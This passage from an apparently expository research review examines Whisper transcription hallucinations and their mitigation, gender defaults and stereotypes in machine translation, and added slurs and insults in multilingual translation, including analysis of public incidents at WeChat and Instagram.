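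The obvious approach is to train Whisper on noise and silence paired with empty transcripts. A Malaysian version of Whisper whose training included such audio wrote words for only 16.7% of the room-tone clips and 9.3% of the everyday sounds, but it also missed real speech. It transcribed 41.1% of spoken phrases such as "thank you for watching", compared with 69.8% for large-v3, and returned nothing for 58% of clips in which a word or phrase was repeated. On the probability account, this model had acquired a strong prior against writing anything, without getting better at using the sound as a cue.

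Zolkepli therefore wanted recordings in which people actually say the phrases that Whisper invents. Merging four public lists produced 40,891 phrases in 100 languages, about three-quarters of them from Barański and colleagues' results. Most had turned up only once, and many of those were fragments, so only 3,882 were common enough to use. Zolkepli had speech synthesisers read the phrases aloud and trained Whisper on these recordings alongside noise and silence with empty transcripts. Whisper thus had to learn to transcribe the phrases only when they were spoken.

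In the best of the resulting models, the share of room-tone clips with invented words fell from 61.9% to 2.4%, or from 26 of the 42 clips to one. The same model correctly transcribed 82.7% of the spoken phrases, up from 69.8%. It still produced words for 47.8% of 4,421 real recordings without a voice, down from 99.9%. The starting rate was so high because many of these recordings were included in the test after large-v3 had produced words for them.

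The training also made the model less accurate on speech. Its word error rate on English audiobooks rose from 3.5% to 4.1%. Across 58 languages, its average number of errors per character rose from 0.305 to 0.398, and every model that Zolkepli trained was worse than the original on this measure. The spoken phrases were still clearly worth including. The quietest model, which was trained without them, wrote words for only 7.1% of the voice-free recordings, but it recovered 29.2% of the spoken phrases and made three times as many errors on the audiobooks.

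Zolkepli also tried to find out where in the network the habit is. Whisper's layers contain attention parts, which combine information from different positions, and feed-forward parts, which process each position separately. Training both reduced the inventions more than training attention alone in all 15 matched comparisons, but without the spoken phrases the advantage disappeared. These results suggest that the feed-forward parts are a good place to correct the habit, but they are weaker evidence that the phrases are stored there.

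Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, reduced invented text without any training. They compared the decoder's activity on blank recordings that produced text with its activity on those that didn't, then subtracted the main differences, at most four directions in a single layer. This raised the probability of the no-speech marker, and the average share of blank recordings with invented text fell from 31.31% to 2.44%. For large-v3, the change also made Whisper discard 9.69% of clearly read audiobook clips. A gentler version, which acted only when Whisper already gave some probability to silence, discarded 1.85% of them and left invented text in 3.74% of the blank recordings on average.

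### A habit of subtitles or a trait of the model?

The stock phrases are strong evidence of a learned prior because they recur across thousands of unrelated sounds, have a plausible origin in the training data, and become rarer with further training on different pairs of sound and text.

These sentences are poor evidence of anything like character, and "Thank you" does not show that Whisper is polite. The same model credits a named translator in Arabic and a broadcaster in German, and Zolkepli lists a Russian phrase meaning "to be continued". Politeness would not explain this variety, but different subtitling customs would. There is also no reason to expect that a "Thank you" learned from the ends of videos would make Whisper's transcript of an argument more courteous.

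The amount of text a model invents also doesn't measure how strongly it relies on its knowledge of language. Ginjala and colleagues blanked out 30% of the sound in a large set of recordings. The small version of Whisper added 51,797 words, mostly in repetitive loops. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, whose decoder is a full language model trained on far more text, added 1,353. The two systems also differ in their training data and in how they process sound, so we can't be sure of the cause, but a model with a better command of language doesn't necessarily invent more text.

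Losing contact with the sound isn't enough to make a recogniser invent a sentence either. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) disabled parts of two Nvidia recognisers. When they bypassed the last block of the encoder, one system mostly produced garble and the other repeated itself. None of the 354 outputs they classified was a fluent invention. Apparently a recogniser must also have learned suitable sentences, and Whisper was trained on many subtitles that could supply them.

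The violent and racial inventions are much less consistent than the ones that resemble credits, though they look more revealing because credits wouldn't normally contain such material. One AphasiaBank speaker described a father who planned to climb a tree and rescue a cat called Fluffy. One transcript of that sentence adds people who "fondled her", and another adds "That's my daughter". If only the first transcript had been kept, it might have looked like evidence of a sexual fixation.

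The preceding words probably explain much of what Whisper adds during silence. After a remark about bread and peanut butter, both runs continued with a recipe, although the recipes were different. Many of the AphasiaBank participants were telling stories about accidents and rescues, in which an injury is a natural next event. On recordings without speech, where there was no story to continue, Whisper's most common outputs were harmless. But Barański and colleagues found an obscene threat among the less common ones, so such text can appear even without a story.

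To show that Whisper favours violence, we would need to know how often violence follows similar sentences in film subtitles and other ordinary text. Koenecke and colleagues don't provide this baseline. Violent, sexual and stereotyping inventions appear in about 60 of their roughly 26,000 transcripts, which is enough to matter in a hospital but might be no more than we would expect from the training data. The tendency was also easy to remove. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a version of Whisper retrained to write down exactly what people say. On the recordings that had produced the inventions, it added nothing harmful, although it repeated itself on ten of them.

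The comment about race might be the most interesting of these cases, but a single example is weak evidence. English speakers often mention a person's race when they consider it unusual and leave it out when they don't, and Whisper could have learned this from its transcripts. A researcher could test this by recording "two other girls and one lady", followed by a pause, in many different voices and transcribing each recording hundreds of times. If "Black" appeared much more often than "white", that would be good evidence that Whisper had learned whose race speakers tend to mention.

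## Gender that the source leaves open

Translation sometimes requires specifying a trait that the source leaves out, which transcription never does. Turkish, Finnish and Hungarian each have one pronoun for both "he" and "she", so a system translating from them into English has to pick a gender unless it writes something like "they". Gender is even harder to avoid when translating into Italian or Spanish, because their articles, nouns and adjectives show it too.

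### Early tests with genderless pronouns

Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, gave Google Translate sentences of the form "he/she is an engineer" in twelve languages, using 1,019 job titles from US labour statistics. On average, 58.9% of the English translations had a masculine pronoun, 11.8% a feminine one and 15.9% a neutral one. (The rest had no pronoun that the researchers could identify.)

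The pronouns varied by job, but much less than the share of women workers did. Women held 87% of US jobs in healthcare support, yet "he" was more common than "she" in the translations, at 44% against 25%. In construction, women held 3% of the jobs, but "she" made up about 12% of the gendered pronouns. *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Farkas and Németh, 2020) compared Google's translations from Hungarian with labour statistics and with a survey of how Hungarians see various jobs. It also found bias against both genders, but far more often against women.

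Google Translate's choice of pronoun varied widely with the source language. The same jobs came out 88% masculine from Malay and 57% masculine from Finnish, while most of the Basque sentences got a neutral pronoun. A fixed association between jobs and genders should have produced closer figures, so the results probably depend partly on the translated texts that Google had for each language.

A source can also specify gender through a noun when its pronoun does not. Prates and colleagues' examples include the Hungarian "ő egy ápolónő", which Google translated as "she's a nurse". The pronoun "ő" is gender-neutral, but the noun's ending "-nő" means "woman", as Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026) point out in *ConGA* for the Hungarian word for a female doctor.

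In *She Elicits Requirements and He Tests*, Treude and Hata (2023) used the translation service DeepL to translate English sentences into Finnish, which has no gendered pronouns, and back. The sentences described 56 tasks, as in "As a software engineer, she tests", and the list was run 100 times, each time in a different order. "She tests" came back as "he tests" all 100 times, while "she elicits requirements" came back with "he" six times.

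In the other 94 runs, DeepL wrote "he/she" or "he or she". Only four of all 5,600 sentences kept the original "she". The test therefore measured how readily DeepL chose "he", and it found no task that DeepL assigned to women. The neighbouring sentences also affected the result. When Treude and Hata entered a single task on its own, DeepL always changed "she" to "he", so the 6% applies only to a task in a shuffled list of software tasks.

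None of these tests could show whether a system would have used a clue to the person's gender if the sentence had contained one.

### WinoMT adds a pronoun

In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019) built WinoMT, a test set of 3,888 English sentences about people identified by their jobs. Nearly all the sentences contain a pronoun that shows one person's gender. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", "her" shows that the doctor is a woman, but the nurse's gender is left open.

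Google's Spanish translation used "el doctor" (masculine) and "la enfermera" (feminine). Only the nurse's gender is an obligatory insertion, because the source leaves it open and Spanish requires one. "El doctor" contradicts the source, in which the doctor is a woman, so it is a mistranslation of the kind WinoMT counts.

Stanovsky and colleagues tested six systems on translations into eight languages, using software that identified the gender of the person in each translation. Google Translate gave the right gender in 63.6% of the French sentences, 53.1% of the Spanish and 39.6% of the Italian. All four commercial systems were more accurate in every language when the person's gender matched the stereotype for the job.

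WinoMT's accuracy score doesn't separate systems that use the pronoun from systems that follow a stereotype. A system that makes every nurse a woman will be right about a nurse called "she", whether or not it has connected the pronoun to the nurse. Stanovsky and colleagues put "pretty" before the job titles of women and "handsome" before those of men, which raised Google's Spanish accuracy from 53.1% to 63.5%. They took this as another sign of bias, since the stereotype about the adjective was correcting the one about the job. That may be right, but an adjective next to the noun could also be easier to use than a pronoun several words away.

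A few errors were unavoidable. For example, Spanish has no feminine form of "sastre" (tailor), so no system could have marked a female tailor with that word.

### Prior Bias and Minimal Pair Accuracy

Manna and colleagues adapted WinoMT to measure separately what a model assumes and whether it uses the pronoun. They studied translation from English into Italian with two measures:

- **Prior Bias** is the share of masculine forms among all translations with a detectable gender, when the English has "they" instead of "he" or "she".
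- **Minimal Pair Accuracy** is the share of he/she pairs in which the model gives the right gender both times.

The three models they compared have the same size and design. TowerBase is Llama 2 after further training on text in several languages, including translations. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning on translation tasks.

| Model | Prior Bias (masculine) | Right gender, all sentences | Right gender, women only | Minimal Pair Accuracy |
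|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85.3% | 48.9% | 23.3% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase | 85.6% | 47.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 75.2% | 58.6% | 52.0% | 36.7% |

Guessing the gender at random for each sentence would get both versions right in 25% of pairs. Llama 2 and TowerBase did worse, mainly because they often gave a job the same gender whatever the pronoun. Neither model ever used the feminine form for "mechanic".

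More training on translations hardly changed these numbers, but instruction tuning changed all of them. Accuracy for women improved partly because the model wrote feminine forms more often, which lowered accuracy for men from 78.4% to 72.9%. But the model also made better use of the pronoun. Minimal Pair Accuracy tripled, which writing more feminine forms would not achieve by itself, since a model that always writes the feminine gets every pair wrong. TowerInstruct was still no better at using the pronoun than mBART, an older and smaller translation system, which got both versions right in 38.5% of pairs.

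Prior Bias is an imperfect estimate of a learned prior. Like any count of outputs, it can exaggerate a weak preference. It also averages over all the jobs, so a score of 75% could mean that a model makes every job masculine three times in four or that it makes three-quarters of the jobs masculine every time. The software couldn't find a gender in the translations of 9% to 13% of the ordinary WinoMT sentences. The accuracy figures count these as errors, so they are somewhat too low.

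Manna and colleagues also looked at attention inside the models. Each of the 32 layers has 32 attention heads, and each head gives every earlier word a weight when the model computes the next one. The researchers recorded the weight on "she" while the model wrote the Italian for the job and the article before it.

A few attention heads in the middle layers stood out. In one of them, when the model was writing the job of the person "she" refers to, the average weight on "she" was 0.11 in Llama 2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. The weight stayed at 0.04 or below when the model was writing the other person's job, so these heads apparently respond to the person the pronoun refers to and not to pronouns in general. Masculine pronouns got less attention, which makes sense if the model writes the masculine by default and needs the pronoun only to switch to the feminine.

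Most of the increase in attention came with TowerBase, but the translations improved only with TowerInstruct. Manna and colleagues suggest that further training on translations taught the model to attend to the pronoun, and instruction tuning taught it to use the pronoun when translating.

The evidence for this is only correlational, as they acknowledge. A head can give a word a large weight without affecting what the model writes. The analysis also covers only pairs the model got right, so the same heads might attend to "she" just as much when the model goes on to write a masculine form. A better test would be to switch these heads off and see whether the feminine forms disappear.

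### A masculine default or a stereotype about jobs?

When the source doesn't specify an engineer's gender and a model makes the engineer a man, the cause may be a masculine default or an occupational stereotype. A masculine default is a preference for masculine forms whatever the job, and an occupational stereotype is an association between a particular job and a gender. Either would make a mechanic a man, but the stereotype would make a housekeeper a woman.

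The table below shows the form each habit would produce if a model ignored the pronoun entirely. The last two columns show how often the models gave the right gender for all jobs of the same type as the example, according to Manna and colleagues.

| Example | Default alone | Stereotype alone | Llama 2 right | TowerInstruct right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic, "he" | masculine | masculine | 90.2% | 86.5% |
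| Housekeeper, "he" | masculine | feminine | 70.2% | 58.4% |
| Housekeeper, "she" | masculine | feminine | 39.5% | 65.4% |
| Mechanic, "she" | masculine | masculine | 9.9% | 40.9% |

Llama 2 both defaults to the masculine and follows stereotypes, but the default is stronger. Averaged over the two types of job, it was right about men 56 percentage points more often than about women. It was right 25 points more often when the pronoun matched the stereotype than when it didn't. Instruction tuning cut the gap between men and women to 19 points but left the stereotype gap almost unchanged at 26. TowerInstruct's lower Prior Bias therefore seems to reflect a weaker masculine default.

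Translations from Turkish show the same combination. Ciora, Iren and Alikhani (2021), in *Examining Covert Gender Bias*, ran 1,617 job titles through four commercial systems and got feminine pronouns for 1% to 5% of them, depending on the system, although women made up about 32% of Turkey's workforce. The systems consistently used "she" for nurses, fashion designers and beauticians.

When Ciora and colleagues described the worker as "very good", 13% of these feminine pronouns became masculine, and with "very bad" 38% did. For example, the pronoun for an intensive care nurse changed from "she" to "he" when the sentence called the nurse very bad at the job. The larger effect of "very bad" could reflect a stereotype about competence. But both descriptions made "she" less common, so the systems' use of "she" may depend partly on a learned association with the plain phrase "is a nurse".

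### Ordinary sentences and newer models

WinoMT's sentences all follow a few templates, so Rescigno and colleagues checked the default on more natural English text. They marked by hand every person in a set of sentences and whether the sentence leaves that person's gender open. The Italian translations also left many of these genders open, because Italian often drops the subject pronoun and some adjectives have one form for both genders. When the Italian did show a gender, TowerInstruct made 215 of these people masculine and 35 feminine, and mBART made 221 masculine and 29 feminine.

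In one case, TowerInstruct translated "you're still dry, you're just being nice" into Italian with a feminine "dry" ("asciutta") and a masculine "nice" ("bravo"), though both adjectives describe the same person. A model with a settled assumption about the person's gender would not do this. Perhaps TowerInstruct gave each adjective the form most common in that phrase.

Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, tested some more recent commercial models. They translated WinoMT into Basque, which has no gendered pronouns. This removed the clue to gender, so either gender would be acceptable in the next translation. They then had 15 systems translate the 1,827 Basque sentences into Spanish, French or both. All of them, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Google Translate, favoured masculine forms.

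Murillo and colleagues also compared the share of feminine forms for each job with the share of women who do it in the Basque Country. In Spanish, the correlation was 0.49 for GPT-5, the highest of any system, and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4. A low correlation is not a sign of fairness here, because a model that made everyone a man would have no correlation at all. (Outside translation, *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports a similar skew when models generate media, though not when they answer direct questions.)

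The systems overrepresented men most among housekeepers, 96.5% of whom are women. The ranking divides the model's masculine share by the real share of men, so jobs with very few men can easily rank highest. Nurse was the only job that several systems regularly made feminine. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might do better with more.

A model can use clues to gender well and still guess when there are none. In *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025), GPT-4 chose the right pronoun in 89% of sentences where logic determined it, such as one about which of two people wants to be an athlete. When nothing determined the pronoun, GPT-4 almost never stayed neutral, and in sentences about leadership and professional success it wrote masculine pronouns four to six times as often as feminine ones. The standard for neutrality was strict, though. The reference translation for a Finnish sentence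 about a king and a queen is "One is helpful and kind", which few English speakers would write.

Miao, Zhu and Jiang (2026), in *Provenance Loss and Repair in Multilingual Compaction*, tested five Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, which are among the newest in this research. The models translated English customer messages into short notes in Spanish, French, Italian or Portuguese. A customer with a name like Taylor Lin might write "I was exhausted", which in Spanish is "agotado" for a man and "agotada" for a woman. In 74% of these notes, the models wrote only one of the two forms. That figure counts masculine and feminine guesses together, so it doesn't show which gender the models prefer.

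The same models added personal details much less often when they could leave them out. Japanese honorifics can show that someone is senior, but a sentence is also correct without them, and the models added seniority in only 14.5% of notes. The comparison is loose because seniority is not gender, but it suggests that these models add personal details mainly when the grammar requires them. This is what one would expect if the models have priors about people but no disposition to bring those details up.

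Such a guess can affect the model's later answers. Miao and colleagues studied notes because AI assistants often keep a note and delete the original message to save space. In a small separate test, deleting the original made the model about 21 percentage points more likely to later give the guessed detail as an answer.

### The masculine as the unmarked form

Spanish and Italian grammar could explain much of this. In both languages, writers traditionally use the masculine for mixed groups and for people whose gender they don't know. If the English leaves a developer's gender open, an Italian translator may also write "lo sviluppatore". Llama 2's Prior Bias of 85% would then show that the model has learned how Italians write, not that it expects developers to be men.

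Murillo and colleagues accept this as part of the explanation for their Basque results. It also fits some of the cases that Rescigno and colleagues counted. In one of their sentences, several people were "completely convinced" of a suspect's guilt, and both systems wrote "convinti", the masculine plural traditionally used for a group whose members the writer doesn't know.

The explanation is less convincing when the sentence is about one particular person. In Italian, a woman says "sono contenta" for "I am happy", so a translator who writes "sono contento" presents her as a man. Italian readers would not take the masculine form here as neutral.

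Convention also doesn't explain why the gender depends on the job, since a rule for people of unknown gender should apply to nurses as much as to engineers. If the model writes "infermiera", the feminine form, simply because it is the usual Italian word for a nurse, then Italian usage itself connects nursing with women, and the model has learned the connection from it.

The explanation also fits poorly with translations that ignore clues about gender. In one WinoMT sentence, a janitor dislikes the baker "because she always messes up the kitchen". Google's Spanish translation uses the masculine "el panadero" for the baker but translates "she" as "ella". The word "she" shows that the baker is a woman, so the convention for unknown gender doesn't apply. The system may still have failed to connect "she" with the baker and fallen back on the convention.

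Systems sometimes translate a man's job with a feminine word. Manna and colleagues show that in September 2025 ChatGPT translated "housekeeper" into Italian as the feminine "la governante", in a sentence that called the housekeeper "he". In *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models*, Vanmassenhove (2024) found that Google Translate used the feminine "kleuterjuf" when translating "my husband is a kindergarten teacher" into Dutch. A rule that favours the masculine could not produce these translations, but a stereotype about the job could.

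Translations between English and Turkish are informative too, because neither language has masculine and feminine nouns as Italian does. Models may have learned from older texts to use "he" for anyone, as was once standard in English, but that would not explain why they use "she" for nurses and beauticians.

Ciora and colleagues found that, going from English to Turkish, Google translated "my sister is a soccer player" with the Turkish for "female sibling" but "my brother is a soccer player" with just "sibling". Across all four systems tested, men were more likely to get an explicitly male word when the sentence gave them a stereotypically feminine job, trait or activity. Turkish grammar doesn't require marking gender, but Turkish speakers also tend to mark women's gender more than men's, so the systems may have picked up this habit of treating men as the normal case from them.

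Convention, then, probably explains much of the overall masculine share in Italian and Spanish, but little of the variation between jobs. An overall figure such as 85% is weaker evidence of the gender a model associates with a job than the difference in masculine share between mechanics and housekeepers, or than the effect of replacing "he" with "she".

Translators can also often avoid specifying the person's gender. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) includes gender-neutral translations into Italian, German and Spanish, such as "il membro della Commissione" ("the member of the Commission") for "the Commissioner". The noun "membro" is grammatically masculine but can refer to anyone. A model that writes "il Commissario" therefore uses the most direct wording, though the grammar allows a neutral alternative.

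### When a product offers both genders

In 2018, Google Translate began to offer both feminine and masculine translations for some sentences. This lets users see that the source is ambiguous and choose the version they need, but makes it harder for researchers to see which gender the system would otherwise favor. Treude and Hata chose DeepL because Google Translate offered both versions and ChatGPT added disclaimers. They argue that such measures don't address the bias in the training data and are unlikely to catch every grammatical form in which it can appear.

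Later tests support them. Ciora and colleagues ran their experiment in April 2021, more than two years after Google introduced the feature, and Google's system still gave a feminine pronoun for only 1.11% of the jobs. DeepL is another example, since it often gave "he or she" when the sentence was part of a list but always gave "he" when the sentence was on its own.

Miao and colleagues show that a model can produce neutral output while its prior stays unchanged. They told their models to write both forms, as in "agotado/a", whenever the message didn't state the detail. Across gender and the family relationships they also tested, the share of notes with an unsupported single form fell from 58.7% to 4.3% for the largest of the three Qwen models and from 45.3% to 8.0% for the larger of the two Gemma models. The instruction didn't change the models' weights, so the old guesses will return if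 it is left out.

The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, largely failed to follow the instruction and still wrote a single form in 53.7% of these notes. For such cases Miao and colleagues added a check that works like the likelihood ratio for a gender cue. The software computes how much more probable "agotada" is than "agotado", first with the customer's message and then with the message blanked out. If the message doesn't raise the odds of the form the model chose by a factor of at least 2.7, the software replaces it with "agotado/a". This check, which removes the model's prior from the decision without changing the model itself, brought the rate down to 20.7%.

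When Vanmassenhove asked GPT-3.5 for alternative translations in each possible gender, the answers often contained new biases and mistakes.

Changing the weights is more promising, but even then a better output doesn't prove that the model's associations have changed. Zahraei and Emami trained mBART to write "one" when a pronoun's gender was open, and its accuracy on their test rose to 87.6%. The model may still associate engineers with men and have only learned to write "one" in sentences of this type. TowerInstruct is better evidence of a real change, because it relied more on the pronoun as well as writing fewer masculine forms.

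To find out whether a fix has removed a prior, a researcher would have to test the model on cases the fix doesn't cover. If a product offers two versions for ambiguous pronouns, the test could use sentences whose translations show gender only in an adjective. With access to the probabilities, the researcher could also compare "il" with "la" just before the model writes a job title. If "il" is still much more probable for mechanics and "la" for housekeepers, the model has kept its associations and the product is only hiding them.

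## Slurs and insults absent from the source

A translator working into Italian has to give an engineer a gender, but no language's grammar requires adding an insult. An insult with no basis in the source therefore seems to be better evidence about a model than a masculine noun is, and it may tempt readers to make the larger claim that the model is prejudiced.

Most of the evidence concerns added toxicity in Meta's translation models. Its rates count offensive mistranslations as well as insertions.

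### Counting insults with word lists

For *No Language Left Behind*, Costa-jussà and colleagues compiled lists of offensive words in 200 languages. Professional translators started from an English list of profanities, insults, hate speech, sexual terms and body parts, and could add about forty items of their own. Software now called ETOX uses these lists to flag any sentence that contains an entry as a separate word, so it doesn't flag "bass" for containing "ass". A translation has added toxicity if it contains more listed items than its source.

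Flagging words from a list is transparent, because anyone can see which word caused the flag, but it makes mistakes. Many entries are offensive only in some contexts, such as "prick", which can also mean to pierce with a needle. Chinese and Burmese don't separate words with spaces, so the software has to infer where each word begins. The lists also began in American English, and some of its insults have no equivalent elsewhere. *ReSeTOX* (2023) points out that the software can't detect an insult made up of ordinary words.

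Costa-jussà and colleagues tested the lists on a collection of online comments. The English list caught 71% of the toxic comments, and 63% of the comments it flagged were toxic. In the languages that their model translated reasonably well, the lists caught only 23% of the toxic comments on average, and 56% of the flags were right. The comments in these languages were machine-translated from English, which may have removed some of the insults. *MuTox* (2024) found that "stupid" and "fool" were the least reliable entries in English, while flags for common swear words were usually correct.

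When the measured rate of added slurs and insults is low, most of the detections can be false alarms. People who checked the detections for *SeamlessM4T* (2023), a paper on Meta's speech translation model, found that 80% to 84% of those in translations out of English were wrong.

### Half a million sentences about people

In the main study, *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà and colleagues translated 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages with a 3.3-billion-parameter version of Meta's model. The sentences come from HolisticBias, a dataset that combines templates, nouns and nearly 600 descriptions of people, as in "I am a disabled parent". The descriptions cover 13 categories, including ability, ethnicity and sexual orientation. ETOX found no offensive words in the English sentences.

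The word lists flagged between 0% and 5% of the translations, depending on the language, with an average of 0.36%. All but 13 languages were below 1%. The range stops at 5% partly because the researchers dropped languages above that level, judging the word lists for those languages to be faulty. Six languages exceeded 2%: Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin. Four of them are low-resource languages, meaning that no more than a million sentence pairs are publicly available for training.

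The category with the highest rate, 3.0%, was made-up words such as "blicket" and "coodle", which don't name a group. The rate was 1.5% for sexual orientation, 0.7% for gender and sex, and 0.4% for ability. Some of the made-up words have slang meanings, and "doff" resembles "dof", South African slang for "stupid". Even so, the result suggests that an unfamiliar word can be enough to make the model add an insult.

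Native speakers then checked every flagged sentence in eight of the translation directions. The last column gives the confirmed cases as a share of all sentences.

| Translation into | Flagged | Confirmed | Confirmed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 4,951 | 1.05% |
| Basque | 4,802 | 4,757 | 1.01% |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 1,827 | 0.39% |
| French | 898 | 897 | 0.19% |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 765 | 0.16% |
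| Catalan | 158 | 158 | 0.03% |
| Chinese (simplified) | 49 | 20 | 0.004% |
| Chinese (traditional) | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Except in simplified Chinese, most of the flagged insults were real, though over a third of the Persian ones were false alarms. The speakers also checked up to 300 unflagged translations per language and found that ETOX had missed at most 2.9%. But they counted only other forms of words already on the lists, so we can't infer much from this about insults the lists lack.

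The rates also depend heavily on the sentences being translated. When the same model translated a standard test set of formal text, the speakers confirmed only five offensive words across all eight directions. HolisticBias consists of short, conversational statements about people, many of them unusual ("I love being chubby"), so its rates don't represent translation in general.

### How much the loss of the source explains

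Costa-jussà and colleagues report that source contribution correlates significantly with toxicity in 84% of the languages with any toxicity, but the relationship is weak. On average, source contribution was 40.1% for the toxic words and 40.7% for the others. Their test checked whether the median source contribution differed between toxic and non-toxic translations of the descriptions by more than chance would explain, and with so many sentences, even a tiny difference can be significant.

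The test also doesn't show which median was lower. In a second test, the researchers checked whether toxic words were more likely to have a source contribution below 40%, the paper's threshold for a probable hallucination, and found that they were in 59% of the languages. When the researchers compared whole languages, they found no significant relationship between source contribution and toxicity.

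Source contribution was more useful when combined with a measure of stability. The researchers checked whether the translation of a description changed when they replaced only the noun, say "parent" with "kid". When the translation was unstable and source contribution was low, 0.60% of translations were toxic, compared with 0.30% overall. This group contained only 22.3% of all toxic translations, so relying too little on the source is probably one of several causes of added insults.

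### Rates for speech and for newer models

*Seamless* (2023) measured added toxicity in the second version of SeamlessM4T, which translates speech directly. When the model translated spoken HolisticBias sentences into text, the rate was 0.10% as measured by ETOX, down from 0.23% for the first version. As measured by MuTox, a classifier trained on human-labelled examples, the rate was 2.84%, down from 3.12%.

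The large gap has several possible causes. A classifier can recognise insults that contain no listed word. But Costa-jussà and colleagues cite evidence that classifiers wrongly associate the language of minority groups with toxicity, and HolisticBias contains many words for such groups. The two averages also cover different sets of languages, and each leaves out languages in which its tool found nothing.

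*Omnilingual MT* (2026), a paper on translation for 1,600 languages, has the most recent figures for language models. It reports rates of added toxicity below 1.5% across 207 languages, for systems that included Google's Gemma 3 and a set of translation models built on Meta's Llama. The paper also introduces a classifier, OmniTOX. Given one toxic and one harmless sentence, it ranks the toxic one higher about 86% of the time on average, but only 66% of the time in its worst language. The researchers could test the classifier in just 30 languages, so a low rate in most of the others is hard to interpret.

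### Three routes to an insult

The simplest cause is a wrong word choice. The Meta model translated "gangly" into Catalan as "malparit" ("bastard"), and it turned the word for "claw" into "penis" in a Kurdish sentence about a dinosaur. Source contribution was 68% for "penis", which is consistent with a misread word. *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (2023) suggests that many added insults arise because models can't translate rare words accurately. Other wrong choices have roughly the right meaning but the wrong tone, as when "queer" becomes the Spanish insult "marica".

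A model can also produce an insult because it relies too little on the source. A Wolof sentence about biological clocks came out in English as a remark about "a bunch of self-absorbed idiots who live in their own little world". The source contributed 35% to the prediction of "idiots", which depended mainly on the word just before it, "self-absorbed".

Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, found offensive text almost only in hallucinations for low-resource languages, including more than one in eight of the Tamil hallucinations. The same offensive phrases recurred across models and unrelated sources, and the researchers traced such patterns to the training data. If a phrase appears whatever the source is about, it is weak evidence about the people the source mentions.

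The third cause is an association between a group and an insult. In *Seamless*, the English "Hi I'm a dark-skinned sister" was translated into Portuguese as "Eu sou uma irmã escura e estúpida" ("I'm a dark and stupid sister"). Nothing in the English corresponds to "estúpida", and the rest of the translation is close to the source. This looks like racism learned from text, but one example isn't enough to rule out the other two causes.

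To tell them apart, a researcher can translate sentences that differ only in the group named, and then repeat the test with other words for the same group:

| Cause | Another group in the same sentence | Another word for the same group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word choice | insult disappears | insult disappears |
| Loss of the source | insult often remains | insult often remains |
| Association with the group | insult disappears | insult remains |

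For the Portuguese example, the test would replace "dark-skinned" with "light-skinned" and "tall", and then with "Black" and "brown-skinned". It should use many nouns and templates, because changing one word can alter a translation for trivial reasons. The comparison words should also be about equally common, or a difference between groups may only reflect how rare the words are. Where the probabilities are available, the researcher could compare how likely "e estúpida" is after each description, which would reveal a weak association even if the phrase had not appeared in the output.

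HolisticBias comes close to this design because its sentences differ only in the description. In 75.6% of the toxic translations, the offensive word corresponded to the description rather than the noun or the template, so the insults were not random. The most affected descriptions include "gay", "lesbian" and "queer", but also "barrel-chested", and hair terms such as "dirty-blonde" had relatively high rates of toxic translation too. The rarity or ambiguity of the words explains several of these results better than hostility does.

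The frequent offensive translations of "Black" are harder to explain in this way because the word is so common. Costa-jussà and colleagues think the translations may reflect racist associations with the colour. The rates of offensive translations for "white" in the same sentences, and for other words that refer to Black people, would help test this.

### Three public incidents

In 2017 Ann James, a Black American theatre director in Shanghai, texted her colleagues that she was running late. The Chinese messaging app WeChat translated the neutral phrase "hei laowai" ("black foreigner") in a colleague's reply as the N-word. According to Sixth Tone's *WeChat Apologizes for Translating 'Black Foreigner' as N-Word*, the slur appeared when the sentence also contained a negative word such as "late" or "lazy", but WeChat translated some other sentences neutrally. The *Guardian*'s report, as reproduced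 in the AI Incident Database, also lists "thief" among the negative words.

WeChat apologised and said it had fixed the problem. The Independent's *WeChat translates 'black foreigner' into the N-word* reports that the company blamed its translation algorithms, but that doesn't explain why they produced the slur.

Strictly speaking, this was a mistranslation, because the slur replaced a phrase in the source. But a bad dictionary entry would have produced the slur in neutral sentences too. Most likely, the system had learned it from hostile English text, so a negative word in the sentence made it more probable. This would mean the system associated the slur with complaints. Someone could have tested whether it also associated Black people with laziness by entering "the foreigner is lazy" and checking whether the translation described the foreigner as Black.

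In 2023, Instagram inserted the word "terrorists" into its translation of a user's profile. The profile contained the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and an Arabic phrase meaning "praise be to God". 404 Media reported that Instagram translated this as "Praise be to god, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom". Without the word and the flag, the Arabic phrase was translated as "Thank God".

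Meta said it had fixed a problem that "briefly caused inappropriate Arabic translations", but six days later it still hadn't given a cause. Gabriel Nicholas, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told 404 Media that the association must have appeared somewhere in the system's training data, though he and his colleague Aliya Bhatia stressed that outsiders couldn't be certain. Of the three incidents, this is the best evidence of an association with a group, but the user removed the group's name without replacing it. Substituting "Jordanian" and a Jordanian flag would have shown whether the system added "terrorists" for Palestinians in particular or for any Arab nationality.

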